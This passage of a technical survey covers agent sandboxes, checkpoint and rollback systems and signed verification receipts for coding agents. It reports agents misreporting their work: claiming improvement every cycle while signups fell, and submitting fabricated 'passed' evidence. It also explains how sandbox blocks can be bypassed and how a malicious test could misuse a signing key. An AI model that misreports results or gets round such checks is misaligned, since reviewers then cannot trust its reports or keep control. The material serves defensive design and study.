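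Starting a fresh session for every test avoids this and is enough for many code repairs, but it doesn't help when the task needs a running program, such as a server the agent has started. In their study of Crab, Wu and colleagues measured how often this matters by replaying recorded agent runs, crashing the sandbox once at a random point in each, and restoring different parts of the state. Each column covers 100 tasks.

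| Restored after the crash | Terminal-Bench, Claude Code | Terminal-Bench, iFlow | SWE-bench, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| conversation | 13% correct | 8% | 9% |
| conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| conversation, files and running programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Terminal-Bench's varied shell tasks often need background programs, while SWE-bench's bug fixes depend mainly on the final patch. The middle row may be low partly because a replayed agent can't notice a missing server and restart it. But results were also low in a separate test with a live model, where restoring the conversation and files rescued only 34 percent of 50 Terminal-Bench tasks. A crash also ends running programs, whereas a file rollback leaves them running with outdated memory. The figures therefore show how often tasks depend on running programs, but not how often an outdated session causes misleading test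 results.

### How DeltaBox saves files and memory

*DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that restores files and running programs together, usually in about two milliseconds. The sandbox runs inside a small virtual machine. Its three main parts are DeltaFS, which handles files, DeltaCR, which handles the memory of running programs, and a coordinator that synchronizes the two.

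DeltaFS is a modified OverlayFS that can switch layers while programs keep running. Ordinary OverlayFS fixes its list of layers at mount time, so going back to an older list means restarting any program that has files open. That took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the researchers' workloads.

DeltaCR relies on *forking*, a Linux operation that creates a second process with the same memory as the first. The two processes share that memory until one of them writes to a page (usually 4 KB), when Linux copies only that page (copy-on-write).

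To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox goes through these steps:

1. The coordinator waits until the agent's process has finished its current action and is idle.
2. DeltaCR forks the process and freezes the new one, which becomes the *template*. The original process continues.
3. DeltaFS makes the current writable layer read-only if it contains changes, and puts an empty writable layer on top.
4. CRIU, a Linux tool for saving processes, starts writing the memory to disk in the background, in case the template is lost.
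5. The coordinator registers the checkpoint. Nobody can restore it before this step, so a crash halfway through cannot leave a usable checkpoint with mismatched files and memory.

To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches back to the saved list of layers and adds a new writable layer. Meanwhile, it forks the template. The fork continues from the instruction after the checkpoint, while the template stays frozen for reuse. The new process receives no commands until both the files and memory are ready.

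In the tax example, a checkpoint taken before the edit would pair a layer in which the file contains 0.20 with a template in which `rate` is 0.20. The edit would go into the next layer. Restoring the checkpoint would remove that layer from the list and replace the session with a fork of the template, so the file would contain 0.20 and `rate` would be 0.20 again.

A program may still have a file open when DeltaFS switches layers. DeltaFS numbers each switch and checks the number the next time the program accesses the file, so a read after a rollback returns the restored version. If the file existed only in the abandoned layer, the program keeps using a private copy with no name, and the file does not reappear in its folder.

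Forking in Linux copies only the thread (a separate line of execution within a process) that requests the fork. If other threads or child processes are alive at the checkpoint, DeltaBox skips the template and relies on CRIU, which saves all of them. DeltaBox would also use this slower method if the agent's process had started a Python session as a separate program.

### Timings and what they cover

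Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on SWE-bench bug fixes, using an agent that tries an edit, evaluates it, and often returns to an earlier state to try another. The projects included Django, SymPy, several scientific libraries and some smaller tools. A 30-round search averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. The last column shows these counts multiplied by the mean times, assuming that no checkpoint or restore overlaps with the agent's other work.

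| System | Checkpoint | Restore | Total per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms | 0.3 s |
| CRIU plus copies of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms | 32 s |
| E2B, a sandbox service that snapshots virtual machines | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 40 s |
| CubeSandbox, Tencent's sandbox, also based on virtual machines | 840 ms | 644 ms | 40 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine with incremental snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms | 88 s |
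| Copying the files once and rerunning earlier commands at each restore | 313 ms | 14,221 ms | 396 s |

DeltaBox makes its checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's next response, so they caused no delay in these tests. The 10.8-millisecond figure does not include the background CRIU write. If the template is gone, a restore from the CRIU copy takes 9.3 milliseconds on average. In complete searches, DeltaBox added 1 to 2 percent to the time spent on the model and its actions, compared with 64 to 86 percent for E2B and 74 to 104 percent for CubeSandbox.

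The paper also gives general ranges of 10 to 100 milliseconds for a Btrfs or LVM snapshot and 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds for a Firecracker snapshot. Btrfs and LVM are Linux storage systems whose snapshots save the data on disk but not process memory, so restoring one would leave `rate` at 0.25. A Firecracker snapshot saves the memory of the entire virtual machine. The Firecracker restores in the table took longer than the paper's general range for Firecracker because the test system also had to merge a chain of saved differences.

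DeltaBox is faster partly because it saves less. A virtual machine snapshot covers the machine's kernel and all its files and processes. DeltaBox covers only the task's repository and the agent's processes, and does not restore the kernel or other files. In the experiments, the installed packages came from a read-only disk image, so the agent could not damage them. If an agent could upgrade packages outside the repository, a rollback would leave the upgrade in place.

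Templates also use memory, because each one keeps old copies of pages that the agent has since changed. Without clean-up, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can limit the number of templates and delete checkpoints that the search can no longer reach.

### Crab and TClone

Crab reduces overhead by making fewer checkpoints. It monitors the operating system to determine, after each turn, whether to save nothing, only the files, only the processes, or both. If only files have changed, it pairs the new file snapshot with the last saved copy of the processes, which is still current. Skipping unnecessary process checkpoints is especially useful because they usually took 0.7 to 1 second in Wu and colleagues' tests, while most file checkpoints took under 0.1 seconds.

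The difference grows when many agents share a server. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving everything after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long. Crab kept them within 1.9 percent of the time they took without crashes or checkpoints. Like DeltaBox, it saves checkpoints while the model is generating a response. If the response arrives early, Crab holds it until the checkpoint is complete, so the agent never starts a new action before the last state is saved.

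One of Wu and colleagues' cases shows why an agent may need to restore processes as well as files. An agent was trying to start an emulated computer, but a process left over from an earlier attempt was still using the network port. Repeated kill commands did not end the process, so the agent lost about three minutes to clean-up and waiting. Restoring only the files would not have freed the port. The researchers estimate that restoring both would have shortened the run from 434 to 307 seconds. They calculated this by replacing the clean-up steps in the recorded run with one-second restores.

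*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Much of a desktop's state, such as open tabs, a half-completed form or the clipboard, is not in any saved file. TClone copies the whole process tree, sharing memory and files copy-on-write. It also runs the display software in the same container as the applications. Otherwise the windows would belong to the host, and restoring the container could leave them inconsistent with the programs.

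With 16 copies running at once, cloning took about 10 seconds in TClone and more than 50 seconds with CRIU. Complete tasks ran up to 1.5 times as fast in TClone as with CRIU, and 1.9 times as fast as with cloned virtual machines. The cloning times can't be compared directly with DeltaBox's millisecond times, because a desktop is much larger than a coding agent's process. One test workspace, with the Chromium browser open, had 168 processes and about 2 GB of shareable memory per copy.

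Committing memory is harder than committing files. If the user has kept working in the original desktop, TClone can merge the two sets of files with existing tools, but it can only replace a program's memory as a whole. Accepting the agent's copy of a word processor would presumably discard any unsaved text the user had typed in the original since the copy was made.

### Repeated checks from one state

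A verifier can rerun checks from a full checkpoint. DeltaBox already uses its checkpoints this way when its search evaluates an edit. It makes a checkpoint, runs the tests, records the result and restores the checkpoint. Restoring removes the caches and temporary files that the tests created in the repository, so the next step starts from the state that DeltaBox tested.

DeltaBox can also start repeated trials from one baseline quickly. Each additional copy took between 0.55 and 5.1 milliseconds to start, for up to 64 copies, and had its own writable layer. Starting 64 trials would add at most about a third of a second to the time the tests take. A verifier could use these copies to check whether a newly failing test is flaky, by running it many times on both the state before the edit and the state after it. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026), from a research group at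 Columbia University, lists similar uses for the group's own branching tool, such as comparing several candidate fixes and retrying a failed step from a clean state.

Trials that start from the same memory are not fully independent, however. Many random-number generators, including NumPy's global one, keep their state in memory, so every copy starts with the same state. A test that fails only on certain random values might then pass 64 times in a row. The verifier should give each trial a new seed unless it is trying to reproduce a particular failure.

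None of the three systems gives a reviewer a readable account of what each command changed. In DeltaBox, each layer contains the files that changed between two checkpoints, so a harness that checkpoints after every command could turn the layers into a list of file changes. Crab clears its record of file changes after each checkpoint, so a harness would have to save the record first.

Changes in memory are much harder to read than changes in files. Linux can report which pages a process has written to, but not that a value such as `rate` went from 0.20 to 0.25. A verifier can use a memory checkpoint to return to a state and test it, but a reviewer who wants to know what happened still needs the file changes and a log of the commands.

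DeltaBox's checkpoints may not last as long as a verifier needs them. It stores its layers and CRIU copies on the virtual machine's own disk, and its clean-up is designed for search, where abandoned branches are no longer needed. Crab runs on the host, outside the sandbox, which is a better place to keep a rollback reference.

### Open connections

A checkpoint cannot restore a connection to another computer, because the computer at the other end is not rolled back. Both ends count the data they have sent and received, so after a rollback the restored program's counts would be out of date. If two copies of the program were running, both would try to use the same connection.

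TClone therefore closes external connections when it makes a copy, and each copy has to reconnect. It rebuilds connections between programs inside the workspace, since it has both ends. DeltaBox keeps the connection to the language model in a separate process that it never rolls back, so a request can continue during a checkpoint. Other connections may need more care. For example, reconnecting to a database does not restore an unfinished transaction.

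A restored program may also repeat a request that it sent before the rollback.

### When the conversation and the workspace differ

The model's conversation is also part of the state, but a restore rewinds it only if the harness keeps it in the memory of a process inside DeltaBox. If a program on the host keeps it, as in DeltaBox's integration with the agent framework LangGraph, the restore leaves it unchanged.

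When only the workspace is restored, as in Cursor, old test results and the abandoned edits stay in the context. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe to Resume?* that a genuine pass can then be attributed to files that nobody checked. In the tax example, the conversation might contain a passing test for the 25 percent rate, so the agent could report the change as finished and tested even though the restored file and session both contain 0.20.

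The restored conversation can also be older than the restored files. When an agent runs inside the sandbox, Crab does not save the agent's memory after every turn, because that memory changes constantly. Suppose the agent writes "a" to a file in turn 2 and appends "b" in turn 3, and then the sandbox crashes. If Crab restores the files from turn 3 but the agent's memory from turn 2, the agent will append "b" again, and the file will contain "abb" instead of "ab". To prevent this, Crab logs the model's responses and uses the log to bring the agent up to date without rerunning the old commands.

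Rewinding both to the same point avoids these mismatches but discards the record of the failed attempt. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the conversation and adding a notice to the model, after the restore, that a rollback has happened. The notice includes a description of the restored state and a summary of what happened when earlier attempts continued from it.

This seems the best default for an agent that is still working on the task, because it keeps that record without hiding the rollback. There is little evidence for the notice, though. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to saved states scored 15 times as high as one that could not, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the extra attempts. For verification, the notice should also list the test results that no longer apply, because a model with "all tests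 passed" earlier in its context may not infer that this result came from the abandoned state.

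## Verification receipts tied to a baseline and a snapshot

A test result may no longer apply after a rollback or a later edit. A *verification receipt* is a signed record that ties a test result to one baseline, one state of the files and one environment. Before a harness commits a change, it can compare the receipt with the workspace and block the commit if they don't match.

### Claims and measured deltas

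Receipts matter partly because agents don't always report their own results reliably. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that repeatedly edited a website to attract more signups. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of invented users would sign up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The simulator ran on a network the agent could not reach. It also reused the same random numbers within each run, so chance could not make an improvement look like a loss.

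In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator either accepted it or rolled the site back. The simulator measured the delta, here the difference in signups between the proposed version and the last accepted one. Park and Choi tested three kinds of evaluator in three runs each, with six cycles per run, for 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but signups fell or stayed the same in 56 percent of them. Because the agent always claimed an improvement, its claims couldn't help a verifier tell good changes from bad ones.

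| Evaluator | Accepted when signups did not rise | Accepted when signups rose | Best accepted version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 95.0 signups | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the diff | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's measurement | 0%, by design | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The original site had 33.3 signups on average. The stronger model was told to reject changes by default, but it still approved some that followed sensible-sounding advice. One added an opening section with a list of benefits, which made the page heavier and reduced signups by 23. On a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, the same model made no mistakes. A reviewer who sees only the files may therefore be good enough for checking requirements visible in them, but not effects elsewhere.

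One run in which the agent judged its own work also shows why the choice of baseline matters. Signups went from 33 to 47, 95, 104, 98, 97 and finally 91. The last three versions had 65, 64 and 58 more signups than the original site, but each had fewer than the version just before it. A harness that works in a loop therefore needs a new baseline after every accepted change. It should also keep a rollback reference to the version with 104 signups.

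This was a pilot with one agent model and simulated users. Park and Choi also widened their definition of false progress from no change in signups to no change or a loss. The wider definition is more sensible, but the result depends on it, because every unproductive change that the first two evaluators accepted on this task was a loss. The simulator also doesn't account for the quality of signups. When the agent removed the email verification step, signups rose, but some of the new ones might have been worthless.

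Jarmak reports a similar gap in 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks. One of the four models submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved only 44 percent. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) counts repeated test runs, commit hashes and snapshot diffs as hard evidence because accepting them does not require trusting the agent. A receipt stores such evidence in a form that another program can check later.

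### What System F signs

*Beyond the Agent Harness* describes System F, Lei Hua's pipeline for running coding agents on six projects, mostly in healthcare and elderly care. Its verifier runs on a host outside the agent's sandbox, where it hashes the files and environment itself, runs the checks and signs a receipt with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the receipt and that nobody has altered it since.

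The signature guards against forgery. *Nidus* (2026), which describes another system for AI-assisted engineering, reports that an agent submitted fabricated evidence with the status "passed" for features it had never tested. An agent without the signing key can still write such a record, but the record will fail the signature check.

A verdict depends on the baseline S0, the delta, the environment E and the set of checks C. System F's receipt covers most of these:

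| Field in the receipt | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Repository and business identifier | the project and, presumably, the task |
| Baseline commit | S0 |
| Snapshot digest, a hash of the files under test | S1, the state after the change |
| Environment digest | E |

There is no separate field for the delta because S0 and S1 together determine it. None of the listed fields identifies C.

A receipt is valid for at most one hour, with a 30-second allowance for differences between clocks. If a reviewer takes longer, the checks have to run again. The time limit adds little protection for the files and the environment, since any change to them would alter their hashes. It is more useful for things the receipt doesn't cover, such as the list of required tests or an online service that the tests call.

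A snapshot can contain at most 50,000 files or 1 GB. The file limit would barely cover the 48,218 live files lost in the September deletion.

### Drills with altered and outdated receipts

Hua tested whether System F would refuse receipts that it should not accept:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the receipt or signs it with the wrong key | `SIGNATURE_INVALID` |
| The receipt has expired | rejected |
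| The business identifier, baseline or environment differs | `BINDING` |
| The code changes after the verifier signs | `STALE_TREE` |
| Nothing has changed | `ACCEPTED` |

Suppose the verifier signs a receipt at 10:00 and the agent edits one file at 10:05. The signature is still valid and the baseline is the same, but the files no longer match the snapshot digest, so System F returns `STALE_TREE`. The digest protects test results the way fingerprinting a diff protects a review. *Loop Engineering* (2026) reports such a case from a working deployment, where the code had changed and the workflow stopped instead of reusing the old approval and test results.

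Six further runs on a Linux machine tested the whole process. The verifier returned `NOT_PASSED` for a change that Hua had broken on purpose and `PASSED` once it was repaired. It also rejected a receipt with a placeholder instead of the environment digest. Accepting placeholders would have been a serious fault, because two different environments could then share a digest.

The drills are good evidence that the rejection logic works, but their summary omits the number of repetitions and whether Hua changed the business identifier, the baseline and the environment one at a time. If all three changed together, a verifier that compared only one of them would also have passed.

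*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, in which an agent's statement that work is "tested" or "done" counts only as a claim until current evidence supports it. The open-source implementation rejected all 18 classes of tampering that the researchers tried. Both results are limited to the manipulations that the researchers thought of.

### Running new tests on old code

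A receipt can have a valid signature even if its tests are poor. One way to check the tests is to run them on the baseline, where the defect is still present.

Hua did this for a defect in a medical form. The old code passed all ten of its existing tests, so those tests could not detect the problem. The repaired code passed all 12 tests in a new suite, while the old code failed two of them, both on boundaries in Unicode, the standard for encoding text characters. Only those two tests are evidence that the repair worked. Both versions pass the other ten in the new suite, so those tests can show only that the repair did not break what they cover.

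A new test can also fail on old code for a reason unrelated to the defect. For example, it may call a function that the repair introduced. The verifier should therefore read the error message as well as the result.

In a second case, Hua wrote the checks before two systems each tried to repair a defect that left an outdated request for clarification on the screen. The original code failed 18 of 35 back-end checks and 32 of 38 interface checks, and both repairs passed all 73. But one of the repaired versions still displayed "clarification needed" on one page after the user had answered. None of the 73 checks covered that page, so a receipt for this version would have been genuine even though the defect remained.

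The program that grades the tests can also be wrong. In a separate comparison of two ways to run the same agent, Hua's grading script parsed Git's output incorrectly and produced wrong verdicts. Hua regraded 40 results and repeated eight runs. The corrected grader accepted five patches known to be right and rejected every unrepaired baseline. Any team can test a verifier this way before trusting it, using only a few old defects with known repairs.

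The test is worth repeating from time to time, because a check can decay as the code around it changes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A stale check starts to reject good work, and somebody soon complains. A hollow check still runs but no longer constrains anything, so nobody notices. The paper predicts that hollow checks will be the more common problem, and proposes replaying a fixed set of examples through each check as the repository develops. If a known bad version starts to pass, somebody should examine the check.

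### Failure counts from two sandboxes

The unexplained failure counts from System F's two sandboxes came from the repair of the clarification defect. Here, a failure means the program gave the wrong result, and an error means the test itself could not run properly.

| Run | Failures | Errors | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired code, restricted sandbox | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Repaired code, external sandbox | 7 | 12 | 4 |
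| Baseline, environment not recorded | 7 | 12 | 4 |

Failures and errors add up to 19 in every row, so the totals don't show that the restricted sandbox caused extra tests to fail. If the suite was the same size each time and each test counted once, two more tests passed in the restricted sandbox than outside it, because two fewer were skipped. Two tests may have failed inside the sandbox but produced errors outside it, and two that passed inside may have been skipped outside. The 19 problems inside and the 19 outside could also have involved entirely different tests.

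The match between the second and third rows is no more conclusive, because equal totals can hide newly broken tests, as in the example with 200 tests. The code, packages or settings may also have differed between the two runs of the repaired version, because Hua's summary does not record them. Hua has since added a script that checks the environment before a run.

To settle the question, someone would have to run the same commit with the same packages in both sandboxes and compare the results test by test. The digests in receipts would have shown whether the files and the environment were the same, but not which tests failed. To cover that, a harness could save the individual test results in a file and include the file's hash in the receipt.

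### When the rules change after the checks

System F's listed fields do not identify the set of checks, so a receipt might remain acceptable after the rules change. Suppose the verifier signs a receipt at 10:00 and the team makes another security test compulsory at 10:20. The code and the environment still match, so the receipt could pass until about 11:00 even though nobody has run the new test. Hua presents this as an open question about the design and has not observed it happening.

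Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a *frozen verification baseline* that would close this gap. Unlike S0, it consists of the standards for judging a change:

frozen baseline = (requirements, acceptance criteria, risk level, policy hash, evidence rules)

Once verification begins, nobody can weaken these standards for the change under test. Each piece of evidence must match the exact state of the files and the hash of the frozen policy. In the example, a changed policy would have a different hash, so the 10:00 receipt would no longer be enough to commit the change. Hua reports that Proof-or-Stop also ties its evidence to hashes of the policy and the commands that ran.

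The evidence rules limit what each source can establish:

trusted properties = properties claimed ∩ properties the source is allowed to establish

Suppose a test program submits a record with two claims, "tests passed" and "a person approved this". The program is allowed to establish only the first, so the intersection contains only that claim. Under Koch's strict rule, the harness rejects the whole record because of the second claim. A pass from one source also can't cancel a failure from another on the same requirement. If the harness keeps earlier failures, this prevents an agent from repeating a check until it passes and then submitting only that result.

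In Koch's scheme, the harness rechecks everything immediately before it merges or deploys the change. This is stricter than System F's list of fields and probably better suited to changes that are hard to undo. But the scheme is mainly a design with reference code. Its tests show that the code follows the rules in prepared scenarios, and Koch does not claim that the scheme works better in production.

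### Where the signing key lies

Signed records of this kind are older than coding agents. *in-toto*, presented in 2019, uses cryptography to verify each step in a software supply chain, the path from source code to a released program. *SLSA* is a specification for recording the details of a software build, including the builder, settings and dependencies. Koch points out that such a record can establish where a program came from, but not that it does what its users need.

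At its stricter levels, SLSA requires that user-defined build steps have no access to the material used to sign the record. Verification needs the same separation, because a verifier has to run code and tests that the agent wrote. If that code could read the private key, a malicious test could use it to sign any receipt. The signature would be valid, so none of the drills would detect the forgery.

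The records behind System F do not describe how it keeps the agent's code away from the key while the tests run. System F runs its checks and publishes the results on one virtual machine under one system user, and the scheduler holds an administrator token. Hua acknowledges that this separation is weaker than SLSA's third build level requires. None of the drills had an agent try to reach the verifier. Park and Choi did test this in their experiment, confirming before each run that the agent could not fetch a secret string from the simulator's host, even when they gave it the exact address.

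It would be safer to run the tests in a disposable virtual machine that doesn't contain the key and pass the results to a separate signing program. This would protect the key, but a malicious test could still falsify its own result.

IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) proposes a common format for a related kind of receipt that covers decisions about an agent's tool calls. Each receipt records the tool's name, the decision and the time, and anyone with the public key can verify it offline. A receipt can show that a command was permitted, but not that its result was correct. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that has not become a standard.

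### False passes and unfinished work

Hua has no data on how many false passes the receipts prevented. The same person designed, ran and evaluated System F, and its code repository covered only about four weeks. A second project had passed a trial run of the verifier but had not yet used it on a real task.

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that enforced checks help. They compared ways of controlling an agent's work and counted trials in which the visible tests passed but hidden tests failed. This was rare even when the agent worked in a simple loop, happening in 31 of 1,800 trials (1.7 percent). It happened in 14 trials when the system added a reviewer but did not enforce its verdict, and in 2 when the system refused to continue without an adequate review. The last two methods used similar amounts of computing, so enforcing the verdict seems to have mattered more than having a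 reviewer. But all the trials used one family of models and only 24 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could have strongly influenced the results.

Strict rules can also prevent good work from being finished. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, tested a system that advances a task only if the identifiers of the task, files, report and review all agree. They gave each method 30 minutes per task on 20 software repairs:

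| Method | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Agent with an independent reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of LoopSkill's 19 scored runs reached its final acknowledgement, so none of its seven correct repairs counted as finished. The published statistics imply that, on the 18 tasks that allow a direct comparison, the agent with a reviewer solved every task that LoopSkill solved, plus four more. The researchers had planned 140 runs but stopped at 60 after seeing interim results, so they treat the study as exploratory.

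These results don't measure the overhead of receipts alone, because LoopSkill also sends work between separate agents, requires formal reports and waits for an outside signal before it finishes. Comparing a few hashes takes very little time next to those steps. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the repair to the model and moving the mechanical parts of the procedure into ordinary code. For receipts, the harness should therefore fill in the commit hashes and digests, so that the agent doesn't spend time copying identifiers or lose a correct repair by mistyping one.

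## Sandboxes shipped with coding agents and the commands they cannot run

A test can pass or fail because of the sandbox it runs in, so a receipt should include the sandbox in its record of the environment. Most coding agents now come with a sandbox, but most of these only limit what a command can reach. A sandbox can also keep a command's changes separate from the real files, as YoloFS does with staging.

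Suppose a script tries to delete the user's Documents folder and the project's `src` folder. Claude Code's sandbox would block the deletion of Documents, because by default commands can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It would allow the deletion of `src`, which is inside the project. The sandbox makes no copy and Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover shell commands, so the user would have to restore `src` from Git or a backup.

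### Six agents compared

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares the sandboxes of six agents. The table below updates that comparison from the vendors' documentation, except for Gemini CLI and OpenCode, another command-line agent. *Seatbelt* is macOS's built-in sandboxing system. *Bubblewrap* is a Linux tool that starts a command with a restricted view of the files, and *seccomp* blocks selected requests to the Linux kernel.

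| | On by default | Mechanism | Can a blocked command run again outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | no | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | yes, unless the user turns this off |
| Codex | yes | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, its own design on Windows | yes, with approval |
| Cursor | yes | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock and seccomp on Linux | yes, after a second model has reviewed the command |
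| Gemini CLI | no | Docker | not stated |
| OpenCode | no sandbox | none | every command already runs outside |
| Copilot in VS Code | no | bubblewrap on Linux | not stated |

Codex used Landlock at the time of the researchers' comparison, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap as the default on Linux. Users still can't give a running command access to another folder, because bubblewrap fixes the command's view of the files when the command starts.

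The defaults also differ in what they allow. Codex blocks network access. Claude Code asks before a command connects to a new server, but it lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Its sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's file-editing tools run outside it. In VS Code, the sandbox leaves outbound network access on, according to Microsoft's *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code*.

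A command can run outside the sandbox even when the sandbox is turned on in the settings. If the computer can't support the sandbox, Cursor goes back to asking for approval, while Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Claude Code also has a setting that prevents it from starting in that case. A harness that keeps records for verification should therefore log whether each command ran inside the sandbox.

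### Approving a run outside

When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the model can ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user must approve the request. In auto mode, the decision is made by a classifier, a second model that judges commands. The mode that bypasses permissions requires no approval. A rule that allows a command, such as `curl`, also approves running it outside the sandbox, which may surprise a user who added the rule only to avoid prompts. Codex asks the user by default, but the user can have a reviewing agent handle these requests instead. If that review fails or times out, Codex doesn't run the command.

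NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends requiring approval each time an agent needs an exception to the sandbox, because an attacker could later exploit a saved exception. However, Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off, which leaves them with less protection than a few saved exceptions would.

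If a command fails because it needs one more folder or server, allowing access to just that is better than excluding the command from the sandbox. Anthropic recommends this where it works, and reserves exclusions for trusted tools that can't run in the sandbox at all. An excluded command has the user's full access, so `docker compose *` is a safer exclusion than `docker *`, which covers everything Docker can do.

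### Docker Sandboxes and files that run later

Docker Sandboxes runs the agent in a small virtual machine. Docker's *Architecture* describes this as full isolation, with a separate Docker daemon (the background program that manages containers). NVIDIA also prefers virtual machines, because Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers all share the host's kernel.

Even so, the default direct mount doesn't hold changes apart. Edits reach the host at once, including edits to files that later run there with the developer's full access. Docker asks users to check several kinds:

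| File | What makes it run | Does `git diff` show a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks in `.git/hooks` | a Git commit, a push or another Git action | never |
| Settings for continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests of pushed code | a push | only if Git already tracks the file |
| Build files, such as `Makefile` and `package.json` | a build or an installation | only if Git already tracks the file |
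| Editor settings, such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | opening the project | only if Git already tracks the file |

`git status` never shows Git hooks because Git doesn't track the contents of its own `.git` folder. It does show other new files, unless Git ignores them.

Docker suggests listing the hooks with `ls -la .git/hooks/`. This shows names, sizes and dates but not contents, so it works best for spotting new hooks. Comparing hashes with a baseline would be more reliable. The baseline should also include `.git/config`, since Git can run programs specified there.

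A developer has to review the files before doing anything that could run them. Opening the project in an editor to read the changes may start a task that the agent added, and making a Git commit as a restore point may run a hook.

Other agents prevent some of these edits. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to Git's hooks and settings and to the editor folders `.vscode` and `.idea`. Cursor has similar rules on macOS, and Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only. These rules sometimes block legitimate work. For example, `git checkout` fails in Claude Code's sandbox if it needs to replace a protected file. Build files can't be protected this way because agents often need to edit them, so changes to them always need review.

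### Working on a clone

Docker Sandboxes can also hold changes apart. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | When changes reach the user's copy | Can the agent use Git? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | immediately | yes |
| Worktree on the host | immediately, but only in the worktree's folder | no |
| Clone mode | when the user checks out or merges a fetched branch | yes |
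| No host folder | when the user pulls the work from a Git server | yes |

In clone mode, the sandbox makes its own clone of the repository and can only read the original. The agent works on a branch in the clone and makes Git commits there. The user then fetches the branch and compares it with the main one:

```
git fetch sandbox-<name>
git diff main..sandbox-<name>/my-feature
```

The Git commit that the clone started from is the baseline, and the user accepts the changes by merging the branch. The review is more complete than with a direct mount because comparing two commits also shows new files. Any hook the agent installed stays in the virtual machine, since fetching a branch doesn't copy hooks. Fetching does copy build files and CI settings, so the user still has to read them before building or pushing.

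Docker removed the earlier `--branch` option in the same release that introduced its replacement, clone mode. Docker called `--branch` a convenience and not a security boundary because the agent still had the full repository mounted.

Clone mode has some limits as a record:

- Fetching copies only Git commits. Docker warns that removing a sandbox deletes everything inside it, including the clone, so the user would lose any work not yet fetched or pushed.
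- Docker can copy a sandbox's filesystem to another environment, but that snapshot leaves out both host mounts and clone-mode volumes. It can't serve as a rollback reference for the code.
- The agent may be able to push a branch straight to the team's Git server, which could start CI jobs before anyone has reviewed the changes.
- By default, the sandbox can use the signing keys loaded on the host, though it can't read them. The agent can therefore sign Git commits with the developer's key, so a valid signature doesn't show that the developer approved the change.

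### Work that does not fit in a sandbox

Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 of their 290 reports, or 14 percent, to *sandbox misfit*. Their examples include sandboxes that blocked test suites, project builds and GPU access. The category also covers sandboxes that allowed too much, such as the deletion of project files. The 41 reports include both problems, which the study doesn't count separately.

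A different setup would remove many of these limits. The table lists cases where a team may still decide to run the command outside the sandbox.

| Work | Why it fails inside | Technical limit or cost | What to record if it runs outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds that download packages or write to shared caches | the server or folder is off limits | cost: somebody has to open it | hashes of the project and caches, package versions |
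| Tests that need a database on the host | the sandbox blocks the connection | cost: a copy of the database inside would work | a database backup and results for each test |
| Docker commands in Claude Code | Docker is incompatible with its sandbox | cost: a virtual machine can have its own Docker | project hashes and a backup of the containers' data |
| GPU jobs | the sandbox blocks access to the GPU | usually cost: a suitable container or a separate machine | hashes of inputs and outputs, GPU model, driver version |
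| Changes to a physical device | nobody can copy the device itself | technical | the old firmware, if the device allows reading it |
| Systems without the needed kernel features | the sandbox can't start | technical on that system, cost if an upgrade is possible | system version, hashes and a full backup |

Physical devices are the clearest technical limit on sandboxing. For example, if an agent needs to write new firmware to a circuit board, an emulator can test the firmware first, but firmware that passes may still fail on the real board. A user who saved a copy of the old firmware can restore it if the board still accepts it.

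Kernel limits depend on the system's version and settings. Cursor's sandbox needs Linux 6.2 or later. WSL1, the older way of running Linux programs on Windows, lacks kernel features that bubblewrap needs, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, but WSL2 has them. Ubuntu 24.04 has the features but by default stops bubblewrap from using them. Anthropic's fix is safer than OpenAI's because it makes an exception only for bubblewrap, while the command in OpenAI's *Sandbox* lifts the restriction for every program.

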